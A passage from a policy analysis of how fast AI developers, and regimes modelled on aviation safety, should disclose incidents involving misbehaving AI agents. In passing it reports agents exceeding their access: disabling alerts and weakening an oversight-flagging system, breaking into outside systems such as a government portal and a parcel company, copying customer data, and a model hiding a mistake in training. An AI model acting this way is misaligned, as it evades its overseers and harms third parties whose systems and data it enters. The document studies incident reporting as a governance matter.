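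If 12 October, a US federal holiday, counts as a business day, OpenAI published the earlier case on the twelfth business day after discovery (17 calendar days) and the later one on the tenth (14 calendar days). It met its deadline if it treated both as minor investigations, but missed it if it had classed them as ready for disclosure. Both times are a large improvement on a median of 114 days.

OpenAI also published before it had the answers, as it had said it would. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what the agents did. Mynavi News describes two countermeasures, one of which OpenAI was still building. A rule that required a fix before publication would have delayed the report.

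These were easy cases for the framework, though. OpenAI found them immediately, they happened on its own systems, and it named no outside party that they had affected. It did not have to show a draft to a victim's lawyers or notify a foreign government before publishing. Mynavi News also mentions several earlier cases in which deployment had begun with monitoring switched off, and the quick publication of the October cases does not show how long OpenAI had known about those earlier ones.

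### Lags at other developers

OpenAI was not unusually slow for its industry. The Indian Express reported in September that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened. Google took nearly two months to report the Gemini break-ins described in the previous section.

These lags are not strictly comparable. Google's lag concerns intrusions into other companies, while most of OpenAI's six reports describe behaviour in training or testing that may have harmed no one. A developer that searches its old logs more thoroughly for misbehaviour will also find more old incidents, which will raise its average lag. The Medicare case came from such a search, through 50 petabytes of data. Ranking companies by speed of disclosure could therefore give a lower rank to those that search their logs.

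A developer that publishes quickly gets bad press, while rivals that disclose nothing avoid it. On 16 September, newspapers wrote about six new failures at OpenAI. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe single instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs, but few readers will keep that in mind when only one company supplies the examples. This is a good reason for a common rule. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there is no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that the company hopes its voluntary step will inform shared standards and regulations.

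The Next Web notes that OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials. But the industry has no standard for telling the public about them.

### Australia and Singapore ask to be told at once

The Medicare incident made the timing of notice a diplomatic matter. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his country's "extreme concern". On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened.

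Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied two days later that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident, according to The Straits Times. He gave no number of days and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He conceded that the company should have alerted Australia much faster. OpenAI is now working with the Australian government on recommendations for a formal reporting protocol.

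Lehane argued that some governments would like to be told only after a deep analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He thinks each government should set its own deadline for notification, within common standards modelled on those for software vulnerabilities.

A fast report and a thorough one conflict, but separate deadlines for the notice and the factual account would remove most of the conflict. A government could learn within a day or two that an agent had entered one of its systems, and receive the explanation when OpenAI has one. A government that prefers to wait for the analysis can ignore the first notice. The disagreement between governments also cannot explain the Australian delay, because OpenAI had identified the incident in August and Australia had heard nothing.

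OpenAI's promise is weak because it depends on the word "confident". Confidence is an event trigger that only the company can observe, and an investigator who wants to be sure can always run another query. Some threshold is useful, since a review of 50 petabytes in which AI flags material for human checking will produce many false alarms, and a ministry that receives twenty of them may ignore the next alert. A lower threshold, such as reasonable grounds to suspect unauthorised access, would still filter out most false alarms, and the affected government could help check the rest against its own logs.

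Both governments were asking about the deadline for reporting incidents, so meeting their demands in full would inform ministers sooner but might not inform the public at all. When OpenAI's review of past activity uncovers an incident, OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named. If the organisation declines, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is considerate towards a small company that fears a second attack, but it works less well when the organisation holds other people's data. In the parcel case, the delivery company might well prefer to stay anonymous, and the 4,000 customers whose addresses the agent copied would then not know the account was about their delivery company.

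### A deadline that the reporting company polices

OpenAI's deadlines cover the cases with the least at stake for outsiders. The company said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare and RubyGems intrusions also involved third parties, so they would probably have gone there too, and the parcel break-in looks like another candidate. OpenAI therefore has 12 business days to publish a report on a model that hides a mistake in a training exercise, but no deadline for a report on an agent that breaks into a government portal.

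These cases can reasonably be treated differently, because they take longer to reconstruct, the victim has its own investigation to run, and an early account may be wrong about who was harmed and how. But there should still be a limit, even if it is longer. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face break-in 27 business days after connecting it to its own agents. The break-in was the most severe incident OpenAI had known, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding. The minor case that OpenAI discovered on 9 August took just as long. The Hugging Face case differed in that the victim had already gone public and the whole industry was waiting for an explanation. One heavily staffed investigation suggests that an outer limit of a few months would be workable, though it doesn't prove that every complex case can be finished in six weeks.

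OpenAI alone decides whether to publish a case, and it does so before any deadline applies. Gulf News points out that the company does not commit to publishing every unusual output. According to CNA, OpenAI said that the six reports were not a comprehensive account of known cases and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents that the framework covers. Outsiders can work out the lag only for published cases, so OpenAI could have a perfect record on those even if it had considered many others and decided not to publish them.

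The right of appeal only partly helps with this. It gives engineers a recognised way to object, and they can cite the six- and 12-day limits when they do. But the final appeal goes to senior leadership, so an employee who had appealed in August would have been appealing to OpenAI's leaders. The Next Web recounts Reuters' report that those leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face.

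Bad press is the only penalty OpenAI faces for missing a deadline, and it can rewrite its voluntary framework whenever it likes. Bad press was a strong incentive in September 2026. Altman had just said that the company would not go public that year because of everything happening with safety, and reporters were examining each incident for signs of concealment. The incentive will be weaker in a quiet year, when fewer people are checking whether OpenAI meets its deadlines.

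OpenAI could make its promise easier to check, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing a running list of open cases. The list would give only each case's number, discovery date, track and report due date, and would mark any case closed without a report. Readers could then see, for example, that a case had been on the slow track since the spring, and ask why. An outsider would need access to the internal file of flagged cases to check that the list was complete. OpenAI has allowed something close to this once, when METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of AI, investigated the alignment failures behind the Hugging Face break-in and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

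## Confidential reports with public lessons: NASA's aviation system and the SAFE draft

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, keeps its sources secret forever but publishes what went wrong within months. If AI developers could copy it, an expiry date on confidentiality would matter much less, because the public would already have most of the useful information in the reports.

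The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports.

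### How a report passes through NASA

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, recounts filing one of these reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He had clipped a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, so he thought he had clearance to enter. The incident had no consequences, but the same garbled instruction could cause a collision on a busier day.

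A pilot in this position writes an account of what happened and sends it to NASA, with a name and telephone number on a separate strip of the form. At least two analysts read the account. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as an error on a chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, without revealing who reported it. An analyst may telephone the pilot to fill in gaps. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. In the account, NASA removes the names of people and airlines and shortens the date to the month and year.

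The rest can go into a public, searchable database, largely in the pilot's own words, though NASA does not enter every report. NASA also retells selected reports in a monthly bulletin, CALLBACK. Urgent alerts can go out within days, while a report usually takes some months to reach the database.

In return for reporting, the pilot gets some protection under FAA rules, which bar the agency from using the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation on record in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

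The confidentiality has no end date and does not need one, because the system permanently withholds only the identities of those involved. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can no longer name the reporter.

### Evidence that confidentiality brings in reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, a page from a security company, puts the total so far at roughly 2 million. Some of the growth comes from airlines that forward their employees' reports electronically, so the numbers overstate how much more willing pilots have become to admit mistakes. Still, they show that people will keep reporting to a body they trust, in this case for fifty years. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a software vendor's newsletter, says that no reporter's identity has leaked, and NASA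 makes the same claim.

Danish air traffic controllers used to report very little, because a report could lead to punishment and journalists could request it under the freedom-of-information law. In 2001 parliament made reporting mandatory and the reports confidential, and barred the authorities from punishing a controller who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or drunkenness. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after it. The number of incidents did not rise 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of them must have gone unreported before the change.

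The Danish figures do not show how much of the rise came from confidentiality, because the duty to report and the immunity began at the same time. NASA's system also combines confidentiality with protection from penalties. Both systems concern individuals who fear for their jobs, not a company deciding whether to tell an industry body about its own product.

Pilots file reports with NASA knowing that anyone may read their accounts a few months later, because what they want to hide is their names. NASA's system is therefore good evidence for keeping a reporter's identity confidential, but it gives little support for keeping the incident itself confidential.

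### The SAFE draft and its five deadlines

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, proposed a similar system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chip maker Nvidia had launched the alliance on 27 July, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 when it published the draft a week later. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

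The Linux Foundation's official announcement of 4 August, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), cites NASA's system as an example to learn from. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report, including an AI system entering someone else's computers without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live system after its operator suspects that it has no right to be there. Members would also report some near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not exempt an event from reporting, which matters because several of the 2026 break-ins began in tests.

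In the parcel case, an engineer read the alert at 8 a.m. on 3 March. This table shows how the deadlines would work if every period started at that moment.

| Deadline | What the developer must do | Parcel case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation | 3 March |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 6 March |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report | 9 March |
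| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual account | 2 April |
| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs | 1 June |

The SAFE draft's sequence is better than those in most of the rules and promises of 2026. The parcel company gets its notice before the developer has to explain anything, and the public account is due whether or not the repairs are finished. The draft also sets a deadline for break-ins at other organisations, which OpenAI's framework does not. OpenAI's full report on Hugging Face took only a week longer than SAFE's 30 days, so a preliminary account within 30 days looks achievable even in a hard case.

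The 72-hour step leaves unclear who must be notified. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a duty to notify customers, but the 4,000 people whose addresses the agent copied are customers of the parcel company and have never dealt with the developer. If the duty covers only the developer's own customers, nobody has to tell these people by 6 March. The parcel company could reasonably tell them instead, since it has their contact details, but the rule would then need to give it a deadline too.

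The report that SAFE receives on 9 March would remain confidential. Members would also have to preserve much more evidence than the public account would contain, including the instructions given to the agent, its permissions and a record of each tool it used. A confidential channel suits this material because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, reporting based on public information leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

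The public would see some of this evidence in another form. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and recommended settings. In the parcel case, SAFE could publish a test that checks whether a company's download service forwards requests to the internet. That would help other developers more than a long account of the incident. But a test that reproduces a failure contains much of the technical detail, so SAFE would still have to decide when it could safely publish the test. None of the five deadlines covers that decision.

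SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the alliance came under the Linux Foundation's management. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described SAFE that month as a proposed framework, and the alliance's website, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. There are therefore no figures yet on whether companies would use it or meet its deadlines.

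### An exception wide enough to cover everything

The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, would require members to publish the 30-day account "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". The legal constraint is the hardest to limit, as it is in OpenAI's framework. In the parcel case, the developer's lawyers might point out on 1 April that the parcel company could sue, and the developer would then withhold the account due the next day.

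Accascina asks whether publication is supposed to be safe for the company whose system failed, the users who are still exposed, or the researchers trying to understand the weakness. He worries that embarrassment and commercial inconvenience will quietly come to count as threats to public safety. His CircleID article proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The company could correct errors and point out specific risks, but it would not decide alone whether to publish.

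These four conditions would change the parcel case a good deal. To keep the exception narrow, the developer would withhold only the exact form of the forwarded request and publish the rest on 2 April. It would record what it had withheld and why, so that someone could later check whether the reason was true. A reviewer outside the company could overrule the developer. The exception would lapse after a set period, perhaps 60 days, unless the developer showed that the request still worked against somebody's systems.

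Accascina does not suggest a length for the time limit or name the reviewer. But his argument shows that publishing lessons from confidential reports does not always remove the need for an expiry date. NASA does not need one because it removes the names and then decides what to publish. If the company involved can withhold part of the lesson, somebody has to decide when to publish that part.

The obvious reviewer would be the organisation that holds the reports, and that organisation is the biggest difference between SAFE and NASA's system. NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor sells aircraft. SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and Accascina found no international public institution in the proposal. The Linux Foundation recommends that SAFE operate neutrally, so that no one vendor controls its findings. Infosecurity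 Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Neutrality may then become harder, because the purchase would combine two of the five companies that led the drafting.

Accascina compares this with the management of internet addresses, which the US government handed to a private-sector body after 1998. Questions about that body's legitimacy took until 2016 to settle. He wants public institutions to help define the categories of incident and distribute the lessons from the start, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. This would help spread the lessons, but a reviewer judging whether a company was right to withhold part of a report would need to read the full report, which these institutions could not do.

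He is also right that lessons must reach non-members. United's warning in 1974 reached everyone at United. An AI alliance with 120 members would spread a warning further, but a small developer outside it could still repeat a mistake that every member knew about.

### Lawsuits, silence and missing developers

The SAFE draft offers no legal protection to companies that report. TinyFish quotes its statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that an opponent's lawyer can demand in court the same logs a company saves to help others. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. But Nvidia founded the alliance, and supporting a draft is easier than handing over logs after a real break-in.

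The risk from lawsuits is real, but it is smaller than TinyFish implies when the victim already knows about the incident. A company that expects a lawsuit must usually preserve the evidence anyway, and the parcel company could demand the logs with or without SAFE. SAFE adds most of its legal risk when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident, because the logs might have been deleted within a month if SAFE didn't require the company to keep them. A law could reduce this risk by barring the SAFE report itself from court while still letting the victim demand the underlying logs. The FAA treats pilots' reports in much the same way.

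In a comment under Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argued that it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to grant AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. He added that air traffic controllers can see on radar when a plane enters the wrong airspace, even if its pilot doesn't report it. A body that depends on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no equivalent. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which doesn't exist now.

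That reply does not answer Flores's objection, since a common record is of little use if the worst cases are missing from it. Victims can detect some incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did. But the parcel company, with its easily guessed password, might never have noticed. And when an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to detect it. Brandon James Allen of Mitiga argues that SAFE should cover more of these internal failures, because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own boundaries. He is probably right that the lessons are in these failures, but they are also the ones a company can most safely keep quiet about.

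The companies behind the best-known incidents have not joined either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were outside the alliance when it published the draft, and in October Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found that all three, and Meta, were still missing from the alliance's member list. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say OpenAI was among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also dealing directly with governments. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI supports reporting rules set by law and that Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response.

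SAFE could still learn something about these companies' models, because its members include banks and software firms that may use them. Members would have to report incidents involving commercial systems as well as open-source ones. If a coding agent built on an OpenAI model damaged a member bank's records, the bank could report it, but SAFE would not hear from OpenAI about a test that went wrong inside the company.

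### Would a publication date deter a company?

Under SAFE's 30-day step, a developer would itself publish the account, so it could not stay anonymous as a pilot can. The company would therefore know in advance when it will be publicly embarrassed, and the evidence from pilots does not show that companies would report on those terms.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the bad publicity from a published report would cost a developer $10 million. If the developer stayed silent and an outsider exposed the incident, it would lose $20 million, because hiding the incident would add another $10 million. The expected cost of silence is then $20 million multiplied by the chance of exposure, so reporting is cheaper only if that chance is above 50%. If delaying publication halved the publicity cost of reporting, the threshold would fall to 25%. A $30 million fine for concealment, with no delay in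 publication, would lower it to 20%.

A delay and a fine together would lower the threshold to 10%. The chance of exposure should exceed that for a break-in at another company, which has its own logs, but it might be 2% or 3% for a near miss that left traces only in the developer's files. A publication date would therefore do little harm to reporting of incidents that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, but it could stop reports of near misses altogether.

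Self-driving cars offer some evidence that publishing incident reports does not stop companies from filing them. California requires companies that test these cars to report collisions within ten days. The state's motor vehicle department has received hundreds of reports, which it posts online under the companies' names. However, the companies have a legal duty to report, and a collision on a public street is hard to hide.

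Publication may have more effect on what companies write. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, argues that disclosure rules encourage companies to share the minimum, and that SAFE will work only if engineers rather than lawyers shape the discussion. His company sells tools for investigating incidents, so it has an interest in detailed reports, but the experience with cars supports him. For years Tesla asked the federal road safety regulator to withhold the descriptions in its crash reports from the public data. In 2024 the same regulator fined the robotaxi company Cruise $1.5 million over reports that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A scheme with a publication date would therefore need someone to compare the published account with the confidential one.

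Permanent confidentiality for companies has its own dangers. American airlines can report their own violations to the FAA and normally avoid a fine if they correct the problem. In 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It then kept flying some of them for days, and an FAA supervisor knew. The public found out about a year later, when FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. Secrecy had protected both the airline and the regulator, and neither had a reason to make the problem public.

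The case for handling reports as NASA does is strongest for near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they would be the most valuable reports SAFE receives, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE could keep the company's name secret permanently and publish the pattern once several members had reported it. SAFE has more than 120 members, so this might hide a bank's identity quite well. A frontier developer would be easier to identify, so SAFE might have to wait for similar reports from other companies before publishing.

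A break-in with a real victim calls for different treatment, and the aviation comparison supports this more than SAFE's backers acknowledge. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software controlling an agent is like a flight recorder because it monitors everything the agent does. But NASA's analysts work mainly from what pilots write and tell them. Flight recorders are used by accident investigators, who publish a report that names the airline.

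## Release when the investigation ends: the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates serious aircraft, train, ship, road and pipeline accidents. It determines the probable cause of an accident, recommends changes, and must report the facts, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone. The companies involved may not discuss the investigation publicly until it ends, after which the public can read most of the file.

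This is event-triggered release, but the company under investigation does not decide when the investigation ends. The NTSB also publishes in stages, so the public can learn the basic facts before then.

### How an investigation proceeds

The NTSB controls the evidence from the start. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an airline must preserve the wreckage and all related records after an accident, without waiting for a request. NTSB investigators can enter property, take records and demand testimony. Only they decide when and how anyone tests the evidence. Their investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies unless officials suspect a crime.

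In the first days, a member of the Board briefs reporters at the scene, giving only facts that investigators have verified. A preliminary report follows after roughly a month. According to NTSB's *Media Resources*, the report contains facts collected on scene but no analysis or cause, and journalists should not use it to speculate about the cause.

Investigators then spend months on interviews and tests, and sometimes hold a public hearing. Next the NTSB opens the docket, a public online file of factual reports, interviews and photographs. The analysis comes last. In a major case the Board's members debate the staff's draft at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause, and the agency publishes the final report some weeks later.

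According to *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB generally aims to complete an entire investigation in 12 to 24 months. Recent major cases fit that range. The Board voted on the cause of the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, after almost 17 months, and on the cause of the Key Bridge collapse in Baltimore after nearly 20.

The 12 to 24 months are only an aim, but the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to send Congress a report every July that lists each investigation that has exceeded its expected time and explains why. The report resembles the list of open cases that would make OpenAI's promises easier to check, except that the law requires it. The NTSB has a heavy caseload. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before.

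### The party system and the sanction of Boeing

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees, so it borrows expertise from the organisations involved in an accident. It can designate a manufacturer, an airline or a union as a "party" to the investigation. The party supplies engineers who help gather facts, but it may not send lawyers or insurers, and it takes no part in deciding the cause.

Parties must promptly give the NTSB whatever information they obtain during the investigation, and may not release it before the NTSB does unless the investigator in charge approves. An exception lets a manufacturer tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a safety problem, so confidentiality need not delay the fix.

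Boeing broke these rules in 2024. On 5 January a panel called a door plug blew out of one of its 737 MAX 9 jets shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing became a party to the investigation and signed the NTSB's agreement two days later. On 25 June, while the investigation was open, a Boeing executive gave reporters details that the NTSB had not published and suggested possible causes.

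The NTSB responded within two days. According to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information investigators were producing. It also lost the right to question witnesses at the August hearing, and the NTSB would subpoena it to appear. The agency said it would give details of the releases to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating Boeing. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) called the sanctions rare.

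In its letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) argued that public statements about an investigation must be made "with one voice" to keep inaccurate or misleading information from the public. It found that some of the executive's statements were wrong and others were new to investigators. It also complained that another Boeing engineer had said an incident on a Southwest Airlines jet had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, although investigators had not yet ruled out either.

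There is a good case for this restriction, because without it a manufacturer with a large press office could settle the public's view of the cause before anyone had tested the evidence. But it also silences the people who know most about the accident, so it is tolerable only if the investigator publishes reliably and fairly soon.

### The Washington collision, by date

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. The table shows when the main documents became public.

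| Date | Days after the collision | What the NTSB published |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | 41 | Preliminary report and two urgent recommendations |
| 30 July 2025 | 182 | Docket, with factual reports and transcripts from both cockpits |
| 27 January 2026 | 363 | Board's vote on findings, probable cause and recommendations |
| 17 February 2026 | 384 | Final report |

The urgent recommendations were the most useful part of the early release. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that the NTSB asked the FAA to ban helicopters from part of their route beside the airport whenever planes were using two particular runways. The agency already knew that the route was dangerous, so it acted to protect other passengers without waiting a year for a full explanation of what had gone wrong in the cockpits and the control tower.

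The docket opened on the first morning of a three-day public hearing, which gave outside experts and the victims' families six months to study the evidence before the Board announced its conclusions. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the meeting at which the Board voted that the docket eventually ran to more than 19,000 pages (*Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, 2026).

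The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The final report was nearly 400 pages long, according to Skores's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*. The NTSB gave Congress the complete analysis five days before its planned release so that a committee could prepare for a hearing.

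That analysis shows why it can be worth waiting for investigators to find a cause. Soon after the crash, news reports based on an internal FAA document pointed to a staff shortage in the control tower. One controller had been handling both helicopters and airliners, and *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the finding that this overloaded him. But the tower had enough staff to split the two jobs, and hiring more controllers would not have corrected the supervisor's decision to keep them combined.

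The public had some information to discuss during the wait. By mid-February 2025, Homendy had told reporters that the helicopter's crew might have missed the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner. The final analysis explained that the crew missed those words because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked them.

The investigation also found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport, but had not analysed the data properly or acted on it in time. If AI laws send reports only to a government office, that office could likewise receive a warning and fail to act on it.

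### What stays closed

The NTSB is never allowed to release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but the U.S. Code (2019) requires it to publish a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant. It must publish the transcript at the public hearing if there is one, or otherwise when most of the other factual reports enter the docket.

This arrangement gives readers most of the facts without making families hear a relative die on the news. After the Washington transcripts came out, CBS News reported that one of the airliner's pilots exclaimed "Oh" a second or two before the impact. The first officer's father told the network he hoped to learn more about those final moments at the hearing.

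Investigators could treat an AI agent's raw logs similarly, keeping them confidential and publishing an edited extract by a fixed stage of the investigation. Cockpit recordings are withheld partly to spare grieving families, whereas an agent's logs may contain customers' addresses and a working attack, which an editor would have to remove. Cockpit transcripts are easier to edit because they contain nothing that someone could use to cause another crash.

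Trade secrets get weaker protection than cockpit audio. A company can mark pages as confidential and comment before release, but the NTSB may publish them anyway when it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. It must give the company at least ten days' notice. California's exemption for AI incident reports has no comparable test of whether the public needs the information.

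Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that lawyers can obtain the NTSB's factual material, but that the final report, which contains its conclusions, is not admissible as evidence in a lawsuit. Victims can still sue and prove their case from the underlying facts, so the NTSB is a precedent for making a SAFE report inadmissible while letting courts consider the logs behind it.

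### A deadline that permits delay: ICAO Annex 13

Most countries follow an international standard for these investigations, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains it. The country that leads an investigation must publish its final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. If the report takes longer, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety issues raised.

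The rule suits investigations of unpredictable length. Malaysia could not have explained the disappearance of Flight MH370 within a year, because searchers had not found the aircraft, so a rigid deadline would have forced it to guess. With no deadline at all, it could have said nothing while the search went on. Under the rule, it published interim statements during the search and a final report in July 2018, more than four years after the flight vanished.

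The NTSB published its final report on the Washington collision 19 days after the first anniversary. It had already voted in public and released its findings, so the delay kept little information from readers.

ICAO cannot fine governments that ignore Annex 13. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that states had published final reports for little more than half of the accidents between 2018 and 2023. An interim statement can also contain almost no information. A domestic law could improve on the standard by requiring details such as the remaining work, the expected completion date and the reason for the delay.

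A year between progress statements would also be long for AI. An investigator could apply the same rule but issue a statement every three months, which would take little work because each one need only be a page or two.

### Moving the model to AI

If an AI investigation board had the NTSB's powers, the developer in the parcel case would have to preserve its logs from the day of the break-in, 3 March, so evidence would not be lost to the usual 30-day deletion. The board would also decide what counted as the cause, how much the public needed to know, and when the investigation was over.

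If the board followed the timetable of the Washington collision investigation, the public would get a preliminary account on 13 April, the evidence on 1 September and the final report on 22 March of the following year. OpenAI published its own full report on the Hugging Face break-in 46 days after the agents got in. An independent board would probably take longer, at least to publish its conclusions.

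The developer might well have withdrawn the model by the time the final report came out. An aircraft type, by contrast, can fly for decades, so a recommendation that arrives after two years still protects most of the passengers who will ever board it. If the board found in year two that a particular stage of training had taught the agent to look for security gaps, the developer might have stopped using that method long before.

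But many causes would outlast the model. After the Washington collision, the Board directed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, mostly about routes, procedures and the handling of safety data. In the parcel case, the engineers wrongly believed the test environment was closed, and six hours passed between the alert and the response. Both problems could recur with next year's model, so a late final report is still worth publishing, provided the board issues urgent warnings early, as the NTSB did in March 2025.

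The party system would be harder to copy. Wei and Heim note that companies take part in NTSB investigations partly because they get access to information about the accident, and partly because the agency lacks regulatory power. The NTSB sanctioned Boeing by taking this access away. An AI developer already holds the logs and the model and can rerun the incident itself, so it would lose much less by being excluded. The NTSB's fines would not deter it either, since the maximum in the 2022 regulations was $1,850. A board for AI would need larger penalties for withholding evidence, and probably a rule requiring developers to keep a copy of a withdrawn model until the investigation ends.

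The ban on publishing also needs to change. Applied strictly, it could have stopped OpenAI from publishing its August report without the investigators' approval. If the victim were also a party, it would need approval to release what it learned from the investigation. Other companies may need a warning within days, while their systems are still open to the same attack. An AI board could forbid parties from speculating about causes but let them warn people at risk and confirm that an incident happened.

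The NTSB also rarely has to decide whether to publish methods that someone could copy, because the FBI or local police take over when an air disaster turns out to be a crime. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. An AI agent that breaks into a company is both a safety failure and a security breach. A board investigating such an incident would have to publish the lesson from the failure and withhold the method of the breach, at least for a while.

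### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something like this for computer security. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), modeled on the NTSB. The board began work in February 2022. It sat within the Department of Homeland Security, and its members came from government agencies and technology companies.

The CSRB published three reports: one on a flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of programs use; one on Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers; and one on a Chinese intrusion into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the US government and others. The department committed to publishing what it could after removing confidential material, but had no fixed deadline. The Log4j report appeared about seven months after the flaw became public, and the Microsoft report nearly nine months after Microsoft disclosed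 the intrusion. Those times suggest that investigators of digital incidents can work faster than the NTSB.

The Microsoft case is also the best evidence that a company's own account can't replace an independent one. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a key that let them into the accounts. It told the CSRB in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the CSRB had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside investigator, Microsoft might not have corrected it.

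But the CSRB had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered several federal agencies' networks through a software update, but it never reviewed that case. And because the board was created by executive order, a new administration could end it without asking Congress.

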